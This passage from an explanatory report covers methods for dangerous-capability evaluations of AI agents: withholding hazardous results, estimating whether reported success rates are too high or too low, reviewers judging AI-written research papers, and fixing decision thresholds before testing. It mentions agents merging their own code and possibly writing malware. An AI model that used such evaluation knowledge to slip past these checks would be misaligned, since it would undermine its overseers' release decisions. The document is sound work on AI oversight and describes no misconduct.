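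Some verdicts contain material that evaluators can't publish. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the original paper was not yet public. For hazardous information, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report. Evaluators can protect raters by using codes instead of names, though a code hides very little when each project has only one maintainer.

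Decisions such as whether to release a model can't always wait for a better study, but the evaluator can still state whether a reported rate is likely to be too high or too low. In METR's study, the raw rate probably understates what the agents could achieve with feedback, while the corrected rate may be too high because it ignores false acceptances. False acceptances matter more when deciding whether to let an agent merge its own code, while underestimating the agent matters more when deciding whether it could write working malware.

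In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers knew that an AI wrote the papers, which may have lowered the scores, while the extra day and the requested rewrite may have raised them. Two rejections are too few to rule out that such agents could speed up dangerous research. A company that had to decide now could keep its safeguards in place while more evidence comes in.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend deciding before the test which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability. Evaluators who do this can't reinterpret an inconclusive result under pressure to release. STREAM also requires developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, so readers can tell whether a second verdict is missing because of a real emergency or because of the company's own schedule.
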